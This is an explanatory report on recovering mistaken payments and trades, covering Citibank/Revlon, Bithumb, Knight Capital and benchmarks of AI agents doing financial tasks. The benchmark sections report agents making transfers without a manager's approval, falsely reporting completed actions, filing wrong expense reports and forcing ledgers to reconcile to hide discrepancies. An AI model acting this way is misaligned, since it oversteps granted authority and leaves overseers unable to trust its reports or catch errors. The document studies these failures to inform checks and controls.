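All three men misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third checks didn't catch the error. Citibank's problem was worse than a second approver relying on the first, because even three careful, independent reviews would have failed if each reviewer held the same false belief. A warning that showed about $900 million leaving the bank would probably have been more useful than a fourth approver.

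The checker found the error at about nine the next morning, during a routine reconciliation, and Citibank began sending recall notices that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million, or 43% of the principal. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

The lenders had a strong reason to refuse to return the money. Citibank had paid them the full amount of a loan that Revlon didn't have to repay until 2023, and investors thought Revlon was so close to failure that the debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Park recounts that one employee on the lenders' side suggested that they could "take the money and run".

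Citibank sued within a week, and the district court froze the money. After a trial, the court ruled for the lenders in 2021. The judge concluded that *Banque Worms* protected them because each had received exactly what Revlon owed it and had not been on notice of a mistake.

The Second Circuit overturned that decision on 8 September 2022, for two reasons. First, the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked questions. They had received no notice of an early repayment, although the loan agreement required it, and the statements Citibank sent them mentioned only interest. It was also odd for a company in such trouble to repay its debt three years early. Yet none of the ten managers asked Citibank or Revlon about it. Second, the lenders had no right to repayment in 2020, and *Banque Worms* protected a creditor whose debt was already due. Judge Park would have decided the case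 on the second ground alone.

The appeal court sent the case back to the district court and kept the money frozen. By then, more than two years had passed since the payment and Revlon had filed for bankruptcy. The ruling helps payers, but it leaves *Banque Worms* in place. If the loan had been due and the warning signs had been weaker, the lenders might have kept the $500 million.

Errors of this size are rare, but Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) cites a brief filed in the appeal that lists five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. Citibank could afford years of litigation to recover $500 million. The manufacturer might have a better legal claim to its $48,000, since it owed the supplier nothing more, but legal fees could use up much of what it recovered.

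### Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin credits

Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, made a much larger error in 2026 and corrected most of it without going to court. On 6 February, it meant to give users prizes totalling 620,000 won (about $420), but an employee, not an AI agent, chose bitcoin instead of won as the unit. Bithumb credited users with 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion at the time. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports criticism that the exchange did not require a second approval for such payments.

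Bithumb owned far fewer bitcoins than it had credited. The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging* describes the credits as "ghost bitcoins" on the exchange's internal ledger, equal to nearly 3% of the world's supply. When customers trade, an exchange like this changes the balances in its own database. Nothing moves on the bitcoin blockchain until a customer withdraws coins.

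Bithumb could therefore take back most of the credits by correcting its own records. According to the exchange's timeline, reported in the Turkish news article *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti*, staff noticed the error after 20 minutes and had restricted 695 accounts within 35. Bithumb recovered 618,212 bitcoins, or 99.7% of the total, through account corrections and voluntary returns.

Users had already sold or transferred the other 1,788. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026) reported three days after the error that Bithumb had recovered 93% of these, and by 10 March the exchange put the figure at 99%. Four users refused to return what they owed, so Bithumb sued them for about 714 million won in total. 홍 (2026) reports in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* that Bithumb had won three of the four cases by November. The remaining case, the largest at about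 500 million won, was due for a hearing on 24 November. The three rulings were first-instance decisions, so the users could still appeal.

Bithumb's restitution claims were easier than Citibank's, because it had advertised prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won and nobody could sensibly believe they had won a bitcoin or more. Criminal law was less helpful, because South Korea's Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that cryptocurrency didn't count as property under the embezzlement law. It acquitted someone who had received bitcoin by mistake and moved it to another account. In South Korea, a person who spends a mistaken bank deposit can be guilty of embezzlement. Recipients of mistaken crypto may therefore have less to fear from refusing to return it, although lawyers told Korea JoongAng Daily that courts might reconsider.

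Cancelling the credits didn't undo their effects on other people. The sales briefly pushed the price on Bithumb to about 17% below the wider market, and some customers sold at the lower price. Bithumb reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*), roughly three and a half times the amount it sought in court. *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (Financial Services Commission, 2026) describes a plan to make exchanges strictly liable for users' losses from such errors.

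### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken token transfer

An AI agent made a far smaller mistake the same month, but its owner had no comparable way to correct it. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, had given a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency. *Торговый ИИ-бот случайно перевел пользователю токены на $250 000* (2026), from the Ukrainian finance site Минфин, reports that a user asked the bot for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, supposedly to treat an uncle with tetanus. The bot sent him its entire holding of a token named after it, worth about $250,000 at the time.

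The bot wrote afterwards that it had meant to send four dollars. Another user suggested that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52.439 million because of a fault in the programming interface. Nobody seems to have confirmed either explanation.

The recipient sold all the tokens for about $40,000 because there were too few buyers to take so many at the market price. The story then spread and the price rose until the same tokens would have been worth more than $420,000.

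Even if Pash sued and won, these prices would make restitution difficult, a problem that doesn't arise with a mistaken payment in dollars. The head of South Korea's financial supervisor said of the Bithumb case that the rule is to return the thing itself, not its value. If a court applied that rule here, the recipient might have to spend $420,000 to replace tokens he had sold for $40,000. If it ordered him to return only the proceeds, Pash would get back less than a tenth of the tokens' later value.

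Минфин doesn't report any attempt to recover the tokens, and the bot went on giving away other tokens, so the case doesn't show whether a court would have helped. Short of going to court, neither Pash nor an exchange could correct the recipient's balance, because the transfer took place on a public blockchain.

### Who controls the payee's balance

Bithumb had to recover far more than Lobstar Wilde's owner would have, but it kept the ledger that recorded the mistaken credits and could change its customers' balances by itself. That ability is the second of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration. The first two conditions held for nearly all the credits. The third, that no outsider has acted on the change, failed for the 1,788 bitcoins that users sold or transferred, and Bithumb needed repayments and lawsuits to deal with those.

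Whether a payer can recover a settled payment depends largely on who controls the payee's balance and whether they can act without the payee's consent. With ACH, the payee's bank controls the balance, and the rules let it debit the payee for the types of error they list. With FedNow, the payee's bank also controls the balance but generally waits for the payee to agree before returning the money. On a blockchain, the payee holds the key, so the payer depends on the payee to return the funds or on a token issuer that can freeze them. A company can sometimes improve its chances of recovery by using the same exchange as its supplier. A transfer between their accounts may stay on the exchange's books, where the exchange could reverse a mistake if its terms allowed.

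This control also has risks for customers. Bithumb could cancel 620,000 bitcoins because it controlled its own database, but the same control had let it create them without owning them. On the public bitcoin blockchain, the employee's mistake would have failed at once, because Bithumb couldn't have sent coins it didn't have.

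## Whether an executed trade can be cancelled

Bithumb took back credits that its users had never paid for. An executed trade is harder to reverse, because the other party has agreed to a price and may already have acted on it. US exchanges cancel some mistaken trades, but mainly when the price was far from the market, and an agent can make a serious mistake at a normal price.

Suppose the manufacturer also lets an agent invest its spare cash. The treasurer tells it to buy 1,000 shares of a company whose share price is $50. The agent orders 10,000 instead, and the whole order executes within a second.

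### From execution to settlement

The trade binds both sides as soon as the exchange matches the two orders. In the United States, the remaining steps usually finish on the next business day:

1. **Confirmation.** The exchange reports the trade to both brokers, and the manufacturer's broker sends the manufacturer a record of it.
2. **Clearing.** A clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. The manufacturer's broker now has a contract with the clearing house, which must deliver the shares even if the original seller's broker fails.
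3. **Netting.** The clearing house adds up each broker's purchases and sales. If the broker's other customers sold 6,000 of the same shares that day, it is due only 4,000.
4. **Settlement.** The shares and the cash change hands.

A company can sometimes stop a payment before it settles, but a buyer has no similar right to cancel a trade in the day between execution and settlement. If buyers had that right, they would withdraw whenever the price fell overnight, and nobody would want to sell to them. The manufacturer can cancel only the part of an order that hasn't executed. If the exchange had filled 4,000 of the 10,000 shares when the treasurer noticed, she could still have cancelled the other 6,000.

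### Who loses when an exchange cancels a trade

Suppose the agent bought the extra 9,000 shares from a dealer, a firm that earns money by buying and selling at slightly different prices. The dealer sold them at $50 and bought 9,000 replacements a few seconds later at $49.95, for a profit of $450. An hour later, the price has fallen to $48.50 and the manufacturer asks the exchange to cancel the extra purchase.

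If the exchange agrees, the dealer gets back 9,000 shares that it has already replaced. The replacements cost $449,550 and are now worth $436,500, so the dealer has lost $13,050 instead of making $450. That leaves it $13,500 worse off, the same amount the manufacturer saves. The exchange could also cancel the dealer's purchase, but that would pass the problem on to whoever sold the dealer those shares, and that seller may have already spent the money.

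### When US exchanges cancel trades

Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, including the number of shares. That definition seems to cover the agent's order, but the tests Nasdaq's officials apply to shares are mostly about price.

Only a member of the exchange can ask for a review, so the manufacturer has to go through its broker. The broker must file a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade, though officials may accept one up to 60 minutes after it in some extreme cases, such as a price at more than three times the usual threshold. Officials generally decide within half an hour, and no later than the start of regular trading the next day. Nasdaq charges a broker $250 for each unsuccessful complaint after the first two in a month, which discourages brokers from complaining about every trade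 a customer regrets. The buyer and seller can also agree to cancel, but a dealer that has already bought replacements has little reason to agree.

Since October 2022, exchanges have reviewed very few trades made during regular hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time), because a system called Limit Up-Limit Down prevents trades outside a range around the recent price. The range is commonly 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading. Exchanges created the system after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

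When the exchanges first proposed the bands, some commenters wanted to be sure that trades inside them would stand, according to a rule filing by the exchange operator MIAX (2022). MIAX eventually told its members that such trades would stand, with a few exceptions (*New Clearly Erroneous Execution Rule 2621 Effective October 1, 2022*, 2022). An exchange can still review a trade if, for example, the bands don't cover the stock, the bands weren't available at the time, or the listing exchange had already halted trading.

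When Nasdaq can review a trade, it compares the trade's price with that of the last sale before it. The table shows how far apart the two prices usually have to be before Nasdaq can cancel the trade.

| Last sale | Regular hours, if the bands don't cover the stock | Before 9:30 a.m. or after 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

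When an error affects many stocks within five minutes, the thresholds change to 10% for 5 to 19 stocks and 30% for 20 or more. A widespread fault can therefore be harder to reverse than a single bad trade, because cancelling thousands of trades would leave many more people unsure of what they own.

FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* applies the same percentages to off-exchange trades in listed shares. FINRA can also cancel several days of trades if all of them relied on the same badly wrong information about a share issue. This rule is unusually generous, but it still leaves little time to act because FINRA can't cancel trades that have reached their settlement date.

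The manufacturer's agent paid the market price of $50, so the broker would have no grounds for a review during regular hours. In the evening, the broker would have grounds only if the agent had paid at least $55. A trade at the market price also stands if the agent buys the wrong company's shares or buys when it should have sold, because the cancellation rules correct only wrong prices.

Agents can also trade while their owners are asleep, and US exchanges will soon make that easier. In April 2026, the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of 20% from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., expected to start on 6 December 2026. If a stock closes at $50 and trades at $51 at 7:45 p.m., the bands for that night run from $40 to $61.20, so an agent could pay $61 without reaching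 the limit.

Nasdaq's cancellation rules will also apply at night, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026). A price of $61 might well be far enough from the last sale to qualify for review. But if the agent buys at 2 a.m., the treasurer and her broker have to notice the error and complain by 2:30.

### Quoine's reversal of B2C2's trades

An exchange that cancels trades without a right to do so can have to pay damages. B2C2, a trading firm, used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the market with very few orders. Quoine's system then closed out some other customers' loans by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's software sold those customers the ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set for when the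 software lacked market data.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. It had the same technical power over its customers' balances as Bithumb did, but under its terms a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 sued and won in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). On appeal, a majority of four judges agreed that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades unilaterally (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

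Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The court rejected this argument, partly because the buyers were wrong about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. They had assumed that the platform would never trade for them at such a price. Asia Law Network explains that this kind of assumption falls outside the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets one party escape a contract because the other knew of its error.

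Second, B2C2 didn't have the necessary knowledge. No person at B2C2 had chosen to make these trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output, and the court therefore looked at what its programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the test has two parts:

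- whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the software's offer
- whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake

The relevant period runs from when the programmer wrote the software until the contract was formed. If he had noticed the fault during the day and left the software running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost the case.

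The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have allowed the reversal, because any trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach would help people whose software makes an absurd trade, but it would make outcomes less predictable, because a court would have to decide afterwards which prices were absurd enough to justify a reversal.

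The majority's test doesn't fit a language model well, because the model's developer may not know what price it will offer, and the model may respond differently to the same market on another day. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem for systems that run without a person involved. The manufacturer's case would probably fail before a court reached that question, because the dealer sold the extra 9,000 shares at the market price, and neither the dealer nor its programmer could have known from the order that the buyer didn't want them.

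### Selling the extra 9,000 shares

The manufacturer can still correct its position by selling the shares it didn't want. Unlike a refund from a supplier, this compensating transaction doesn't require the original seller's agreement, because the company can sell the shares to any willing buyer.

The cost depends on the price. The agent paid $450,000 for the extra 9,000 shares. If the company sells them at $48.50, it receives $436,500:

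9,000 × ($50.00 − $48.50) = $13,500 lost, before fees.

The company now owns 1,000 shares, as the treasurer intended, and has $13,500 less than it should. If the price had risen to $51.50 instead, the company would have made $13,500 by luck. A treasurer who waits for the price to recover is choosing to hold 9,000 shares that nobody at the company decided to buy.

The possible loss grows with the time it takes to notice the error. If *V* is the value of the unwanted shares, *σ* the typical daily price movement and *t* the number of trading days before the company sells, the typical gain or loss is roughly

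*V* × *σ* × √*t*.

The formula uses a square root because some of the daily rises and falls cancel out. For $450,000 of shares in a stock that typically moves 2% a day, it gives about $2,500 after half an hour of trading, $9,000 after a day and $20,000 after five days. It leaves out the cost of selling. The company buys at a slightly higher price than it can sell for, and if the stock is thinly traded, a quick sale of 9,000 shares may push the price down further.

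A mistaken purchase of widely traded shares is much less dangerous than a mistaken payment of the same size. A $450,000 payment to a fraudster may be lost completely, whereas $450,000 of shares in a large company will probably still be worth most of that the next day. Trades that involve borrowed money, options or short selling are riskier. In a short sale, a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, so the potential loss has no upper limit because the price can keep rising.

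### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had to trade its way out of a far larger error in 2012. Its software was conventional, not AI, but it could place orders much faster than anyone could check them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete and didn't test the function again.
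2. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician installed it on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work.
3. On 1 August, the eighth server received customers' orders with that setting on, and Power Peg started. It had no way of knowing when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

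Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders over about 45 minutes. These orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff had missed a chance to prevent it. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

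They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but this made the problem worse because further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a faulty software release, but here the previous version contained the fault.

Most of the trades stood because the error affected more than 20 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied, and most of the prices hadn't moved that far. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades. Press reports at the time said that exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to offset the rest by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. Its own orders had pushed many prices against it, so it had often bought high and sold low before it began to correct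 the error.

### Limits on orders and kill switches

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that are reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders with an unreasonable price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates

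The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

Knight had some of these controls, but they didn't cover orders as they left the router. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, and nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule.

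The European Union's main securities law, MiFID II, has similar rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on how many messages their systems send. They must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

A kill function stops further trades but doesn't reverse those already executed. If Knight Capital's losses had built up evenly, stopping its router after five minutes would still have left it with a loss of about $50 million. A limit that blocks the first bad order is better, if someone can define one.

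That would be easy for the manufacturer's agent. A limit of $100,000 per order would allow the 1,000 shares the treasurer wanted, which cost $50,000, and block the $500,000 order. As with payments, the company would also need a daily limit in case the agent split a large order into smaller ones. It shouldn't rely on its broker's limits. Brokers set these mainly to ensure that customers can pay and markets stay orderly, so a $500,000 order from a large manufacturer may be well within them. None of these limits would stop the agent from buying $50,000 of the wrong company's shares.

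### Language-model agents with brokerage accounts

In autumn 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Four lost money, and the worst lost more than half. The losing trades were poor decisions made at market prices, so Nof1 would have had no grounds to ask for their cancellation even under the rules for US shares.

Ordinary investors got easier access to trading agents in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, customers of Robinhood, a US broker, could connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. The agent could read balances and past orders and could buy and sell shares by itself. At first, it couldn't trade options or cryptocurrency, though Robinhood planned to add them. In September, Roberts (2026)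 reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the broker was offering its own agents to millions of users, who could choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The separate account was probably the most useful protection in the May version. According to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*, the agent could use only money that the customer had deposited there. A customer who deposited $60,000 and didn't borrow could buy at most 1,200 shares at $50, so a mistaken order for 10,000 couldn't go through in full. She could also choose to preview orders before they executed, which made the agent close to an advisory system.

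Robinhood also notified customers of every trade and let them disconnect the agent at any time. A customer who reads the notification can catch an error sooner, but she will usually still have to sell the shares at the current price. Disconnecting the agent prevents further trades, much like a kill switch. Robinhood warned in its risk disclosure that agents' strategies can move fast and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

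Robinhood held customers responsible for all of these trades, including those an agent made without asking. In a dispute, its support staff could compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did. That comparison would quickly settle the case of the 10,000 shares, since the treasurer had specified 1,000. It would help less if a customer told an agent to "buy promising stocks when they dip" and the agent bought one that kept falling.

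This difficulty may partly explain why so little public evidence exists of specific errors by trading agents. The products are also new, and a bad trade can look the same in the records whether the agent misread its instructions or followed them and was unlucky. Lobstar Wilde's $250,000 mistake was unusually easy to recognise because the bot gave the tokens away. If it had sold them at the market price a day too early, the transaction alone would not have revealed an error.

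## How often agents execute wrong transactions and how soon the errors are found

Published incidents can't show how often agents make mistakes, because nobody counts the transactions that went right. The best measurements come from simulations, where researchers know the correct result of each task and can check the agent's actions against it. Agents often fail in simulations of long banking tasks, but some of the same models made no payment errors in simpler tests of buying data.

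### Banking tasks in Bank-World

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. In half of the tasks, the agent worked from a single set of instructions. In the other half, it also dealt with a simulated bank manager, who supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed his instructions.

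An attempt passed in full only if it met every requirement. On the single-instruction tasks, the pass rate ranged from 34% for Grok to 55% for Sol. On the tasks with a manager, it ranged from 36.5% to 44%.

These rates include attempts that failed because the agent left work unfinished, so they don't mean that half of the agents' transactions were wrong. On the single-instruction tasks, agents made the right main decision in 574 of 800 attempts but didn't complete the required actions in 173 of those. Unfinished work can be costly, for example if a bill goes unpaid, but there is no mistaken payment to recover.

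Other failures did move the wrong amount of money. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns, less processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. It could either deduct the fees from the credits or pay the credits in full and charge the fees separately. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent deducted the fees and also charged them separately, so the customer paid them twice. All four models made this mistake. In 23 of these attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. In the other four, Grok also overlooked an earlier refund, so the customer received too much overall.

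In another task, the agent had to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. Opus paid the full remaining balances of $19,200 and $13,600 in five of its eight attempts, overpaying by $21,320 each time. The agent also had to update a review note. In 31 of 32 attempts, it replaced the note and dropped the statement that the supporting documents were already attached. This moved no money, but a later reviewer would have lost part of the case history.

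Rupawalla also audited nine tasks in which the agent needed the manager's approval for fee waivers and for payments, transfers and loan draws above $25,000. Agents took at least one such action in 255 attempts. In 41 of those, or 16%, they broke the terms of approval:

- In 31 attempts, the manager had not approved the action beforehand.
- In five, the agent paid more than he had approved.
- In five, it paid less.

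In one attempt, the manager had approved a transfer of $43,650. Gemini then found evidence that supported $51,800 and asked him to approve the larger amount. It looked up the request, which was still pending, and made the transfer anyway. The manager approved the request about three minutes later. All five underpayments came from Sol, which paid off a loan with $33,953.34 when the manager had approved $33,973.81. The lower figure was correct, but Sol should have asked for a new approval before paying it.

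In all of these attempts, the bank's tools let the agent act without a matching approval. Software that checked each action against an unused approval would have blocked all 41, including Sol's correct payments. An agent that reliably waits for permission can still calculate the wrong amount. Grok broke no approval terms in 67 attempts, but it charged the return fees twice in all eight of its attempts at that task.

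Rupawalla used language models, including some he was testing, to help write the tasks, play the manager and grade part of the work. A second grader agreed with about 97% of the first one's judgments, but the two could make the same mistakes. Ordinary code checked the fees and approvals, so those results depend less on the graders. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking his work.

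### Small purchases in the Agent Money Benchmark

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on a narrower task. The agent had to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget, answer a question and submit an expense report. The payments were real and settled in USDC on the Solana blockchain, but the amounts were tiny. One published example had a budget of 2.4 cents.

Each model attempted 80 payment tasks once, for a total of 960 runs. Of these, 175 failed, including 119 (about 12% of all runs) with a payment or budget error.

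Some sellers tried to cheat the agents. When a seller asked for a second payment for data an agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Agents accepted prices above the seller's list price less often, in 60 of 343 cases. The manufacturer's duplicate bill, 7731-A, resembles the requests for a second payment, although the supplier was probably careless rather than dishonest. The bill's new number would make it harder to recognise as a duplicate than a second request for the same item.

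Error rates varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made such errors in 35% of its tasks. Of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which developed the benchmark and runs the gateway that connected the agents to their models. BlockRun therefore has a commercial interest in companies letting agents make payments like these. Several models did poorly, which makes it less likely that the company designed an easy test. It has also published its results and some examples.

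A perfect score on 80 tasks is weak evidence that a model rarely makes errors. A model that gets 3% of payments wrong would still have about a 9% chance of passing all 80, and at 10,000 payments a month it would make about 300 errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.2%, a company would need to see about 1,500 payments in a row without an error.

### Why the results differ

Three of the models took part in both tests, so the difference between the results can't come only from which models the researchers chose.

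| Model | Agent Money Benchmark: tasks with a payment or budget error | Bank-World: attempts that broke approval terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 of 80 | 17 of 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 80 | 11 of 61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 80 | 13 of 63 |

The two columns cover different mistakes, and the agents buying data didn't need a manager's approval for each purchase. But a company that tested Gemini only on small purchases would have had no warning that the model might transfer $51,800 without permission.

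Bank-World's tasks are also long. A typical correct solution to a single-instruction task involves opening 15 documents and making 33 tool calls. If an agent got each call right 99% of the time, and any mistake made the task fail, it would complete 72% of such tasks correctly.

Instructions in Bank-World can also be incomplete. In one task, a customer sells a truck and has $10,105.91 left after paying off the truck loan and some interest. He wants to keep some of it for payroll and use the rest to pay down his credit line, but doesn't say how much to keep. In one attempt, Grok asked and was told $6,000. In another, it noticed the figure was missing, put all the money in the customer's operating account and offered to change the split later. The published purchasing task, by contrast, specifies the calculation, budget and rounding method.

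Dishonest sellers also make the purchasing tasks harder. Agents passed 66% of the tasks that were mainly about such sellers and 90% of the rest. A company that pays only approved suppliers should meet fewer deliberate tricks, so the 52 repeat payments probably overstate how often its agent would pay twice. That count is more relevant to agents that choose their own sellers online.

Failure rates also depend on the grading rules. In one purchasing task, a seller asked for another tenth of a cent for a document the agent had already bought. Sonnet paid and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the document from another seller for a full cent, and passed, although it spent more than Sonnet. Failing Sonnet makes sense because a mistake about who has been paid could cost far more with larger bills, but the failure rate is a poor measure of the amount lost.

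In Srivastava's construction-finance tests, the best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded on 67% of attempts at 40 tasks but completed only 38% of the tasks correctly five times in a row. Because the settings were the same each time, Srivastava attributes the variation to small differences in how the shared servers ran the model. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that does a weekly job correctly once will do so every week.

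If every task had the same 67% chance of success, the model would have completed only about 14% of them five times in a row. The actual figure was higher because failures were concentrated in certain tasks. DeepSeek passed every attempt at the payroll tasks but never passed five in a row on tasks that involved moving information between systems. A company could use repeated tests to decide which jobs to give an agent, although 40 tasks are too few to measure each kind of work well.

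### Tests of longer accounting work

An uncorrected accounting error can affect later work. In 2025, Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, had models close the monthly books of a real software company and compared the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the best models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. The errors grew over the following months. When accounts didn't reconcile, some models forced the figures to match instead of finding the cause.

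Those models are now old, but forcing figures to match would still be a serious problem in an agent that keeps its own books. If the bank balance and the ledger differ by $48,000, someone has a reason to investigate. If the agent posts an unexplained $48,000 adjustment to make them match, the error remains but the discrepancy that would prompt an investigation is gone.

A related problem appeared in FinBalance, a newer test in which models turn source documents into journal entries and then prepare a balance sheet. According to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, the reported balance sheets differed significantly from the ones the models' own entries produced. A company can avoid this particular error by having its accounting software calculate every balance from the posted entries and ignoring the agent's totals.

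Other recent tests come mostly from companies that sell accounting software. DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 tasks, and the best scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In April 2026, ERP News reported accuracy above 90% for classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower for complex work such as the month-end close.

Scores also vary between editions of the same company's test. DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.6%, while DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) gives the same model 80.2%. With a gap that large, it is risky to infer the model's error rate from either score. The categories are also small. DualEntry's description of the test lists 12 questions on bank reconciliation, so one answer changes that category's score by about eight percentage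 points.

People also make mistakes in this work, so a fair test would give them and the agents the same tasks. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the best general models classified 2,000 transactions from four businesses more accurately than outsourced accountants did. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, but Digits ran the test and included a competing product that it sells. The result may well be right for classification, which is one of the easier jobs, but it doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes than people when they send payments.

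### Which checks would find these errors

How soon someone notices an error depends on whether it causes a discrepancy in a record that somebody checks. In another Bank-World task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners, one of whom had already been assigned a $275 debt owed to the partnership. In 15 of 32 attempts, the agent left that $275 out of the calculation. One partner received $165 too much and the others $96.25 and $68.75 too little, but the payments still added up to $40,000, so checking only the total would not have revealed the error.

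The table shows what would reveal some of these errors and whether anyone outside the organisation would have a reason to complain.

| Error | Check that would reveal it | Outsiders with a reason to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Fees charged twice | Recalculating the customer's final balance | The customer |
| Cash divided wrongly among partners | Comparing each payment with the partner's share | The two underpaid partners |
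| Instalments overpaid | Comparing each payment with the amount due | None |
| Payment without approval | Matching payments with the approval log | None, if the amount was right |
| Duplicate bill 7731-A | The supplier's statement, or a search for equal payments to one account | None |

A company is likely to hear quickly about an underpayment, because the payee wants the rest of the money. It needs its own checks to find overpayments, which are also the errors that require it to recover money.

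The agent's own report is not a reliable substitute for those checks. In one attempt at the truck task, Grok told the customer that the bank had released its claim on the truck, when it had only asked another department to do so. In ten of the 175 failed purchasing runs, the main fault was an incorrect expense report. A program could read the bank's records directly instead of relying on the agent's account.

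Well-known cases make detection seem faster than it usually is. Citibank found its $894 million error the next morning, and Bithumb's staff noticed theirs within 20 minutes. Both errors were enormous, and Bithumb's customers began selling the coins immediately, so these errors were easier to notice than a duplicate $4,000 payment. Trustmi found the 59 probable duplicates by reviewing a year of payments, so any that had gone unnoticed until then could have been many months old.

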